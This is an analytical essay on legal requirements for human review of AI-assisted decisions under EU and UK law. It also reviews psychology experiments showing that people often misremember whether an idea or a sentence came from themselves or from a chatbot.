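A related difficulty affects which systems count as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, including those that look for patterns in past decisions and are not meant to "replace or influence" a completed human assessment without proper human review. A program that flags unusual grades after a teacher has marked a set of essays might qualify. If the teacher raises a flagged grade, she may have reread the essay and changed her mind, or she may have deferred to the flag. Laux and Ruschemeier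 note that it is unclear how anyone could prove that the system did not influence her. Before the product goes on sale, the provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies. If the system is exempt, the automation-bias clause does not cover it.

Their main remedy is for the Act's forthcoming technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. The most demanding version would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to find this too costly. A checklist that psychologists have verified would be cheaper.

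### Explanations and published text

Article 86 comes closer to requiring an account of influence. It gives affected people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most types of Annex III system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

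An employer could tell a rejected applicant how the procedure works, for example that the software scores every application and a recruiter reads those that score above 60. The employer can know this without asking anyone to introspect. Or it could explain her individual case, for example that the recruiter gave the score little weight and rejected her for lack of experience. This is an influence claim, and the employer can get it only from the recruiter. The word "procedure" suggests that describing the procedure may be enough, at least about the AI's role. That answer would be more reliable but less useful to an applicant who scored 75 and wants to know why she was rejected.

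Under Article 50(4), a deployer that uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose the use of AI. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Omnibus did not postpone this rule, and the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt notes.

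As with California's exemption for patient messages, a missing label implies a review that the reader can't see. The EU exemption also requires someone to take responsibility, so a complainant at least knows whom to pursue. But the article does not define "human review". An editor who checks an AI-written report on a council meeting against the minutes has clearly reviewed it, while one who only corrects two commas has a weaker claim to have done so, but readers see an unlabeled report in both cases.

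### "Solely automated" decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it.

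The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organizations a reason to put a person in the process. The article applies if a bank's software refuses a loan, but if a loan officer refuses it after seeing the software's score, the bank can argue that a human decided. Laux and Ruschemeier say it is unclear how much human involvement the article requires, and almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human actually made a decision.

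The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA withheld the details of its method and argued that it only supplied information, while the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, applicants would have no way to get an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not be required to.

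As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, the legal test is whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. The score may therefore count as an automated decision even if the loan officer read the entire file and sincerely believes that she made up her own mind.

The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low, so the Court did not have to rely on loan officers' accounts of their own thinking. A pattern across many decisions can show a dependence on the score that no single officer would notice or admit. But the pattern can also mislead, because a careful officer and a good scoring system will often agree when both respond to the same missed payments. It is therefore better evidence of how a bank makes lending decisions in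 general than of why an officer refused a particular loan.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can comply with the AI Act's oversight duties and still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. An employer could train its recruiter, warn her about automation bias and give her full authority to override the scores, and she might still follow them so closely that they determine who gets an interview.

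Regulators have an easier case when no human was involved in a decision. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists the legal grounds as Article 22 of the GDPR and the duty to inform people about the use of their data. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that Uber has appealed. If Uber had paid staff to click "confirm" on each deactivation, the regulator would have had to establish whether they had actually reviewed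 the decisions.

That question is likely to come up in recruitment, where employers that use screening software often have a recruiter who clicks to approve the result. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has chosen automated hiring decisions for its joint enforcement action in 2027.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

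The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but in February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22C. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Other significant decisions can be solely automated if the organization provides the safeguards in Article 22C.

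*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists the safeguards: the organization must tell people about the decision, let them give their side, bring in a human if they ask for one, and give them a way to challenge the result. The safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the result. A benefits claimant could therefore have more rights under Article 22C when software refuses her claim than when an official refuses it on the software's advice. The authority has to classify its own process, and the claimant can hardly challenge the classification if she does not know how the official used the advice.

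Much therefore depends on what "meaningful" requires. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), reported that people often do not know that AI is affecting them, and called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. By Crick's account, the committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

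Outsiders can check some of these conditions, such as what information the reviewer had and whether her manager penalized disagreement with the software. Crick, a scientific adviser in the UK government who writes in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. An official with ninety cases a day and a supervisor who queries every override does not have that. But the condition that the output has not simply shaped the reviewer's view concerns the software's influence on her. An official could meet every other condition and still read a claimant's untidy receipts as suspicious because of a fraud warning at the top of the file. If asked later to explain her decision, she could honestly cite the receipts.

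The committee's report does not change the law. The government had two months to respond and made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

Huq proposes an approach based on existing public law that depends less on the official's self-knowledge. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, a minister ordered a local council to carry out a plan to replace its grammar schools. The minister thought the council could not select pupils for those schools in time because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but had not established whether the council could manage without them. Courts now cite the case for a decision-maker's duty to take reasonable steps to obtain the information a decision needs. Huq argues that when AI materially influences an official decision, those steps should include asking whether the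 system is suitable and reliable.

An authority can document this kind of inquiry. If it uses a fraud score, for example, it can produce the test results and show whether the tests covered claimants like those it now assesses. However, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, questions whether this standard is enough for AI. Huq thinks it can be, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about that system becomes to a rational decision. The authority would still have to judge how heavily it relies on the score, but it could do so from thousands of past decisions rather than one official's memory of why she decided one case as she did.

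## Why memory and introspection can mislead an honest signer

An official who is trying to tell the truth can still describe her own decision wrongly. Psychologists studied such mistakes for decades before AI drafts existed, mostly in experiments with word puzzles, stockings and photographs of strangers. They found that people often infer where an idea came from, or why they made a choice, but feel as though they remember it.

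### How people decide where an idea came from

The leading account of source memory is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* (1993). According to the framework, people infer where a memory came from based on what the memory is like, rather than reading the source from a label stored with it. Zindulka and colleagues list the main clues: perceptual details, the time and place, the accompanying feelings, and traces of the mental work that produced the idea.

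If a radiologist remembers hesitating between "old" and "healing" before she typed a line about a rib fracture, she has good evidence that she wrote it. If she remembers only the line, she has to judge by how familiar it seems or how easily it comes to mind. These are weaker clues, because a sentence she read three times in the software's draft will also seem familiar.

In 1989 the psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy tested how often people unknowingly take someone else's idea for their own, an error called unconscious plagiarism or cryptomnesia. People in a group took turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments. Later, each person tried to recall the items they had named, and then to think of new ones that nobody had named. Someone might offer "cello" as new although a neighbor had said it a few minutes before. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?*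 (2018), participants inadvertently claimed other people's ideas in 3 to 9 percent of cases.

That is a low rate, but the group's answers came from different people with different voices. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) describes a setting closer to work with AI, in which people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles. They plagiarized substantially more than Brown and Murphy's groups. The rate depended on how long they waited before the memory test and how thoroughly they had taken in the words. Three further experiments in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* showed that perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting in which people try to remember all affect the error. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of this research, concludes that source monitoring is the most plausible explanation.

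People also mistake their own ideas for someone else's. *Is unconscious plagiarism evidence that we steal ideas from others?* reports that people who try to recall a partner's answers often include some of their own, and that these errors make up a larger share of what they recall than the partner's answers they wrongly claim as their own. So vanity can't be the whole explanation. A lawyer who wrongly claims a chatbot's argument may be making the same kind of mistake as one who credits the chatbot with an argument she came up with herself.

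### How people explain their own choices

To say accurately what influenced a decision, a signer has to know what caused it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments.

In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

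People can also remember an influence without recognizing its effect. In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, with Tide as the expected answer. Across eight such tests, learning the related pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason, and instead gave explanations such as "My mother uses Tide."

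Students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside made the opposite mistake. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. By analogy, a signer could sincerely overstate an AI's influence, just as she could sincerely deny it.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people judge what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs and mistake this judgment for introspection. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a long job application and varied five details in it, including the applicant's academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

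When readers judged how intelligent the applicant seemed, their reports of what influenced them had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. People who had not read the file guessed slightly better, at 0.98. When readers judged how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders were about as wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same common beliefs about what impresses people, which are right for intelligence and wrong for liking.

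This study can't rule out all self-knowledge. It compared group averages, which can hide individuals who did know what had influenced them, and critics who reanalyzed the data found evidence that people have some access to their mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

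Their theory also predicts that people will report an influence accurately when it is conspicuous and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, for example, can report with some accuracy how much weight they give to different indicators. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to training, since a clinician can recite the rules she learned without observing herself apply them. A radiologist's account of how she reads X-rays in general might therefore be accurate even if her account of why she dismissed a particular shadow is not.

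Two of the blind spots they describe matter especially for AI drafts. One is anchoring, in which a number or example that people have just seen pulls their own estimate toward it. In one study, students learned how one member of a group had behaved and then estimated how the group would behave. They reported relying moderately on this example whether it had affected their estimates strongly or not at all. A teacher who sees an AI's suggested grade before choosing her own is in a similar position. The other blind spot is the influence of things that do not happen. If a draft does not mention a nodule, the omission may reassure the radiologist, but she is unlikely to think of listing it among her reasons.

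### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to ask people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the pairs, he secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

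Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) when they happened. The figure rose to no more than 26% when the researchers included people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Most people explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

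Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society (BPS) that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed but were too polite to say so. The effect also extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) switched jams and teas after shoppers had chosen between them, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

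Professional decisions are less trivial, and people noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose. But regulators and courts often ask for reasons much as Johansson did, by showing someone a result and asking for an explanation. A recruiter shown a list of rejected applicants might give sensible reasons for rejecting someone she had meant to interview but the software had screened out. Her fluency would not be good evidence that those reasons had played any part in the decision.

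### When to ask, and what to ask about

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people's reports can be reliable if researchers collect them properly. In their model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, which briefly holds a small amount of information. Someone multiplying two numbers aloud can say "carry the two" because that step is on their mind. People asked about something they never attended to have to infer an answer.

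There is strong evidence that reports people make during a task can be accurate. In one experiment, people sorted illustrated cards and stated the rule they were following as they went. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon therefore attributed Nisbett and Wilson's results to bad questions. They argued that in many of the studies, people could answer more easily by guessing than by searching their memories, and that too much time had passed for the information to remain in short-term memory. But Nisbett and Wilson say that they and other researchers usually asked at once, often within seconds.

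The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and what intermediate results they reach. Ericsson and Simon point out that people cannot recall how they would have reacted under different conditions, because that was never in their memory. To say whether the draft influenced her, the radiologist would need to know what she would have concluded without it. So even on Ericsson and Simon's more optimistic theory, asking her sooner does not help unless she had settled on her own reading before she opened the draft.

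Timing matters much more for review claims. A hospital that wants to know what the radiologist checked should ask her as she closes the image, not when a patient complains a year later. It should also ask for details. Ericsson and Simon describe someone who says they solved a problem by dividing it into smaller goals. That claim alone might be a guess, but if they immediately name goals that fit the problem and the other evidence, they are probably remembering. Similarly, "I compared the heart with the March X-ray" is better evidence of review than a tick beside "reviewed".

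Even prompt, specific questions may not get a full account of how someone usually works. As mental steps become automatic with practice, people report fewer of them. Reports also become less complete under heavy mental load, so a radiologist on her fortieth X-ray may leave out things she did. Asking people to report things they would not normally notice can also change how they do the task. The radiologist might review the X-ray more carefully, but her report would then not describe her usual review.

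### How AI text weakens the clues

In Brown and Murphy's groups, a neighbor's face and voice helped people remember that an answer was someone else's. Zindulka and colleagues note that AI suggestions, by contrast, fit the writer's topic, can appear directly in her document and can be edited immediately. The finished text therefore looks much the same throughout. They add that people tend to wrongly take ease of reading as a sign that they produced something themselves, and developers train language models to write fluently.

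*Procedural Collapse* (2026) describes how AI changes the work of writing. Without AI, a writer sketches a structure, drafts a paragraph, notices a problem and revises. A language model compresses these stages into one finished draft, so the writer has to evaluate everything at once. The paper's concern is that she will skim. If the source monitoring framework is right, she will also have fewer memories of effort to consult later.

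A writer who accepts an entire AI draft unchanged should be able to tell that she did not write it, because she has no memory of composing it. Odd phrasing may be another clue, since a model can make stylistic choices that she would not have made. Editing spoils both clues, because she removes the phrases that sound least like her and gains real memories of working on the rest.

*Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarizes a 2007 study by Stark and colleagues in which people either imagined or improved other people's ideas. Those who improved an idea were more likely to claim it later as their own, even when asked explicitly about its source. Imagining the idea did not have this effect. Careful editing of an AI draft, which nearly every oversight rule encourages, may therefore make it harder for the editor to say later who wrote what.

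*Placebo or Assistant?* (Skulmowski, 2024) proposes two reasons people misstate their share of AI-assisted work. In the placebo effect, people overestimate their own ability during or after getting help from an AI. In the ghostwriter effect, they know what the AI contributed but do not disclose it. Skulmowski relates both effects to how people think of the tool. They often treat technology as human-like, but when they hand a task to an AI, they seem to regard it as an external aid, like a notebook, rather than a collaborator who deserves credit.

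By this definition, the placebo effect makes people unable to report accurately, and the ghostwriter effect makes them unwilling. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) blurs the difference by describing the ghostwriter effect as the AI's contribution receding into the psychological background. The difference matters in practice because a writer who has lost track of her AI use could check a log of it, while one who is hiding her use already knows what the log contains.

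An experiment with questions from the US law school admissions test fits the placebo effect. Renstrom (2026) reports that people who used AI on 20 questions scored three points higher on average than those who did not, but overestimated their scores by four points. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people who knew more about AI were more overconfident. However, both findings are about how well people thought they had done, and someone can overestimate their score while knowing that the AI supplied the answers.

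### What to expect from AI-assisted work

If these theories are right, authorship claims should be least accurate when a person and an AI share the work. Someone who wrote everything alone, or left everything to the AI, has consistent clues about who did what. But if the AI supplied the idea and the person supplied the wording, remembering the work on the sentence can make the idea seem like the person's own too. Zindulka and colleagues tested this directly in an experiment.

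A signer's confidence is probably a poor guide to accuracy. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to feel certain when they can think of a few prominent, plausible causes, whether or not those causes had any effect. But confidence may still be somewhat useful. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 60% of the participants who missed both of the researchers' changes to their answers were still less confident about those answers than about unchanged ones.

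Signers should also be less accurate about how a draft influenced them than about what they did, because they attend to their deliberate actions but cannot observe the draft's effect on their judgment. They can misremember what they did, too. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* mentions the problem of deciding whether you took your medication or only thought about it, and *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* describes experiments in which people claimed to have performed actions they had only watched. A radiologist with forty similar X-rays might honestly remember checking one that she only meant to check.

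Her claims about her review should therefore become less accurate with delay and repetition, while her claims about the AI's influence may be unreliable from the start. The latter should be more reliable when the influence is hard to miss. If the software circles a fracture she had overlooked, she can probably say accurately that it changed her mind. She is more likely to misjudge the influence of a draft that agreed with her first impression or left something out.

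## Experiments on remembering who produced an idea or a text

Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people think up ideas and put them into sentences, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. About a week later, they asked the participants which ideas and sentences were their own and which came from the chatbot. They could check every answer because their software had recorded the source of each idea and sentence. Such checks are uncommon in research on authorship in AI-assisted writing, which mostly asks people how far a text feels like their own. *Authorship Drift* (2026) notes that few studies have systematically examined both that feeling and what the AI contributed.

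### Forty ideas and forty sentences

The participants were adults in the United States and Britain, and three quarters of them used AI tools at least several times a week. Each worked on eight everyday problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans or help office workers spot scam emails. For each problem, they entered five ideas of a few keywords each. For half the problems, they had to paste the ideas from a chatbot and could delete words but not type any. For the other half, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting.

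They then expanded each of their 40 ideas into a sentence, alternating between writing it themselves and taking it from the chatbot. Everyone therefore worked in four ways: alone, with AI throughout, with the AI's idea and their own sentence, and with their own idea and the AI's sentence.

Nobody told participants that a memory test would follow, and when they came back only 18 guessed that the study was about remembering their earlier work. They saw 60 sentences, 40 that they had produced and 20 that were new to them, each shown with the problem it belonged to but without the original keywords. If they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

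### Who had the idea and who wrote the sentence

The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer in each workflow, from a statistical model that allows for differences between people.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Idea's source correct | Sentence's source correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

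If people had simply forgotten where the AI's ideas came from, they would have been right about half the time. The lowest figure, 37.7%, is below that, so something must have led them towards the wrong answer. One participant took "Resilient Infrastructure" from the chatbot and then wrote a sentence about tough buildings and roads that can withstand floods and heatwaves. A person who sees such a sentence a week later, in their own words, may reasonably conclude that the idea was theirs too.

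People also made the opposite mistake. When they had the idea and the AI wrote the sentence, they credited the AI with the idea 36% of the time. An artist who did this on a copyright application would give up protection for something she had created.

The same figures suggest that people may have judged whose idea it was partly by who had written the sentence. When they had written it themselves, they said "my idea" for 92% of their own ideas and 62% of the AI's. When the AI had written it, they said "my idea" for 64% of their own ideas and 21% of the AI's. The writer of the sentence therefore shifted their answers by 28 to 42 percentage points, about as much as the true source of the idea did (30 to 43 points).

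Answers about who wrote the sentence were much less affected by this. They shifted by about 70 points depending on who actually wrote it, but by only about 10 depending on who came up with the idea. People seem to have known fairly well who wrote the sentence, and to have inferred from that who had the idea.

Writing the sentence may work like improving someone else's idea, which makes people more likely to claim the idea as their own later. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, measured this effect in groups of four students. Each group thought up unusual uses for objects such as a brick, and the students then wrote three improvements to some of the group's ideas. A week later, each student tried to list only their own original ideas. On average, they wrongly included about 1.4 of the 12 other people's ideas that they had improved, compared with 0.3 of the 12 they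 had left alone.

The effect was the same whether the students had improved an idea for their own use or for an elderly person's, so they were not just claiming ideas that suited them. In earlier experiments, the effect persisted when the researchers paid people to avoid it, and it was larger after a longer delay. Perfect and Stark think people mistake the effort of improving an idea for the effort of having it. Expanding a chatbot's keywords into a sentence takes effort similar to that of improving an idea.

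The students falsely claimed only about 11% of the ideas they had improved, though, while the chatbot users falsely claimed 62% of the AI's ideas when they had written the sentence themselves. Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers asked. The students were told not to guess and could leave a line blank, but the chatbot users had to choose between two answers for every sentence they recognized. A disclosure form that offers only "mine" and "AI" also makes people choose when they don't know.

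### Separating memory from guesswork

With two possible answers, a person who remembers nothing will still be right about half the time. Zindulka and colleagues therefore used a multinomial processing tree, which models each answer as the result of a series of steps. A person first either recognizes the sentence or doesn't. If she recognizes it, she either remembers the source or guesses. The model estimates the probability of each step from the pattern of right and wrong answers, and the 20 unfamiliar sentences show how often people say they worked on a sentence without remembering it.

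By this estimate, a person shown 100 of her sentences recognizes 86. She remembers who had the idea for about 34 of them and guesses for the other 52. She remembers who wrote the sentence for about 53 and guesses for the other 33.

When people could not remember who had an idea, they guessed "on my own" 57% of the time, but when they could not remember who wrote a sentence, they guessed "with AI" 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that an idea feels like one's own thought because it has few visible details, particularly after one has worked on it, while a smooth, finished sentence looks like a chatbot's work. An honest person who had forgotten would therefore tend to claim too many of the ideas and too few of the sentences.

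The model also shows that people can name the correct source of an idea much more often than they remember that source, because some of their guesses are right. If a person remembers the source of 39% of the ideas she recognizes and guesses the rest with about even odds, she will name the correct source for roughly 70% of them (39% plus half of the remaining 61%). That is close to the average of the four idea figures in the table.

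However, the most striking result doesn't fit the model, which assumes a single rate of guessing for all ideas. Someone who guessed "AI" 43% of the time would be right about 43% of the AI's ideas even with no memory of them. Any memory would raise that figure, yet people were right about only 37.7% of the AI's ideas when they had written the sentence themselves. Their guesses must have varied with the sentence, presumably because they took their own wording as a clue that the idea was theirs. The researchers tried to model both answers about each sentence together, but that version did not fit how closely the two were linked. They treat the estimates as averages across many sentences, not as a description of any single one.

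### What "it was my idea" is worth

A court or employer knows only what the person claims, and has to judge how likely the claim is to be true. That depends on how often people make such claims wrongly as well as correctly.

Suppose a consultant writes all her own reports, and a chatbot supplies half of the ideas in them. Take 200 ideas, 100 from her and 100 from the chatbot, and assume that she remembers them as well as the people in the experiment did:

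| | She says "mine" | She says "the AI's" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ideas were hers | 92 | 8 |
| 100 ideas were the AI's | 62 | 38 |
| Share of these claims that are right | 60% | 83% |

She claims 154 ideas as her own and is right about 92 of them, or 60%. Her employer could already have assumed a 50% chance that any given idea was hers, because half of them were, so her claim adds little. She credits the chatbot with 46 ideas and is right about 38 of them, or 83%. Her word is therefore much better evidence when she credits the chatbot than when she credits herself.

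These percentages depend on how much she uses the chatbot. If it supplied one idea in ten and her error rates stayed the same, "mine" would be right 93% of the time and "the AI's" 36%. If it supplied nine in ten, the figures would be 14% and 98%. Her error rates would probably change somewhat, because someone who rarely uses a chatbot has less reason to guess that an idea came from one. Even so, anyone weighing her claim needs to know roughly how much she relied on AI overall, and can't learn that from the claim itself.

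They also need to know who wrote the text. If the chatbot had written all of the consultant's reports, she would be right 76% of the time when she said an idea was hers and 69% of the time when she said it was the AI's. She would have less reason to claim the chatbot's ideas, because she would not have written the words around them.

Claims about wording are more reliable. If a person had all the ideas and the chatbot wrote half of the sentences, "I wrote that" would be right 82% of the time and "the AI wrote that" 90%. This favors rules about text, such as the Pennsylvania order that requires lawyers to identify the generated portions of a filing. Even under such a rule, a lawyer who relied on memory alone in a mixed workflow would mislabel about one sentence in five. The declaration proposed for English witnesses also covers content that AI has "influenced", which can include an AI's idea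 that the witness put into her own words, the case in which people did worst.

### Confidence and other clues

People rated their confidence about an idea's source at 85 out of 100 on average when they had worked entirely alone, and at 80 when the AI had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence. Their accuracy, however, was 55 percentage points lower in the second case.

A person's confidence could still be useful if they were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. When asked about the idea, Zindulka and colleagues' participants were about 11 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones for work done entirely alone, and 5 points more confident for work done entirely with AI. In both mixed workflows, the gap was under 2 points and could have been due to chance. In those workflows, where people are most often wrong, "I'm certain that was my idea" is therefore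 no better evidence than "I think that was my idea." Confidence was more informative about sentences, for which it was 6 to 11 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones in every workflow.

At the end, the participants estimated how many sources they had named correctly. They overestimated their scores modestly, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. But their estimates were only weakly related to their actual scores. The correlation was 0.13 for ideas, which could be chance, and 0.25 for sentences. A manager who asked staff how well they remember sources would therefore learn very little from their answers.

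When the researchers asked participants how they had decided, 58% mentioned the style of the writing, such as its tone, length or use of British or American English. Others asked themselves whether they could have thought of the idea. One participant believed most of the answers about ocean plastic were their own because they were "very knowledgeable about that topic". This is inference rather than recollection, as source monitoring theory predicts, and it would lead the participant to wrongly claim every idea about ocean plastic that the chatbot had supplied.

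Participants could have recognized their own sentences by style without remembering that they wrote them. The researchers reply that people who try to spot AI-generated text are usually right only 50 to 55% of the time, far below the 79 to 92% for sentences in this experiment. That comparison is not quite fair, because participants in this experiment only had to tell the chatbot's prose from their own, which should be easier than telling it from a stranger's, and most of them used AI regularly. Some of the apparent memory for sentences may therefore be recognition of style. An attestation based on style can be just as true, but the clue would disappear if the AI imitated the signer's style or the signer heavily edited its draft.

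### Remembering whether something one read came from AI

People also use what they have read, some of which now comes from AI. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people keep track of what came from AI without being asked to.

In one experiment, 101 German speakers were asked to imagine that they were preparing for a pub quiz. They read descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content. They then read 84 trivia statements, each in a mock screenshot of one of the sites. In a surprise test, they saw these statements again along with 42 new ones, and said whether each was new and, if not, which site it had come from.

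The wrong answers helped show whether people remembered the type of source after forgetting the exact site. If they did, they should tend to confuse chatbots with other chatbots and human-written sites with each other. For example, someone who read on ChatGPT that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts, and remembers only that the source was a chatbot, might answer "Gemini" but not "Wikipedia". The researchers used the same family of models as Zindulka and colleagues to separate this partial memory from lucky guesses.

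Metzger and colleagues found that people remembered the statements well but had almost no memory of whether they came from a human-written or an AI-written site. The estimated chance of remembering the individual site was 5% for human-written sites and 1% for AI-written ones. When people had forgotten the site, the estimated chance that they still remembered its type was 12% for human-written sites and 0% for AI-written ones. The estimates for type are too imprecise to show that people remember AI sources worse than human ones. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have paid no attention to sources of any kind, and they plan a follow-up in the United States that makes the sources more noticeable.

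Even an explicit label may not help if readers overlook it. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults a short text about nutrition. For about half of them, a note directly below the text said that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. In the same session, the researchers asked whether the text had said who wrote it. Of the 383 people given the note, 159 said yes, and only 135 (35%) named ChatGPT or an AI.

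Most of the others had probably never registered the note, so they had nothing to remember. This differs from the chatbot experiment, where people had pasted in the AI's words themselves. Better memory or more honesty would not help someone who did not register the source while reading.

The participants also drafted a WhatsApp message telling a friend what they had read. Only 17 of 569 messages mentioned AI, although about half of the writers had seen no note and so had nothing to pass on. The participants came from an online panel and had little reason to care who wrote a paragraph about snacks. A lawyer with a duty to verify her sources would look harder, but she may, like the friend, get the information secondhand. If a colleague emails her a summary of a chatbot's analysis without saying where it came from, she can file the chatbot's argument and truthfully say that she never used AI.

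### How far the findings apply to professional work

Zindulka and colleagues describe their study as the first practical application of source monitoring theory to generative AI, and no direct replication seems to have appeared. The older experiments on improving other people's ideas make the general pattern credible, but the exact percentages come from one task.

People probably remembered less accurately in that task than professionals would in their own work. The participants produced 40 brief ideas in about 75 minutes, switching between using the chatbot and working alone. A lawyer who spends three days on one brief has more distinctive events to remember, such as the afternoon when a chatbot suggested a new line of argument. The participants also had nothing to lose by being wrong, and some may not have tried very hard. They said they remembered working on about a quarter of the sentences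 they had never seen, and on 39% of those that concerned a familiar problem, even though the researchers had given these odd invented names like "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp".

Participants also had no warning that their memory would be tested. A professional who knows she will have to sign a declaration can pay attention to what the AI contributes and check her chat history before she signs. The experiment excluded these aids to measure memory alone.

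Many disclosure rules also require people to remember less than the experiment did. A federal court in Texas, for example, has a rule that concerns only whether a party used generative AI to prepare a brief. Someone can mix up which ideas came from a chatbot and still remember using one. The experiment did not test whether people remember using AI, because everyone in it used AI and knew it.

Other features of real work could make memory worse. The participants could paste and shorten the chatbot's sentences but not rewrite them. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* describes a medical author who typically revises a manuscript about 20 times, and who warns that if an AI edits the text between revisions, it may become hard to say what proportion of the final wording is one's own. No experiment has measured this. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025.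 Newer models may be better at matching a writer's tone, and tools that insert suggestions into a document leave fewer traces than a separate chat window.

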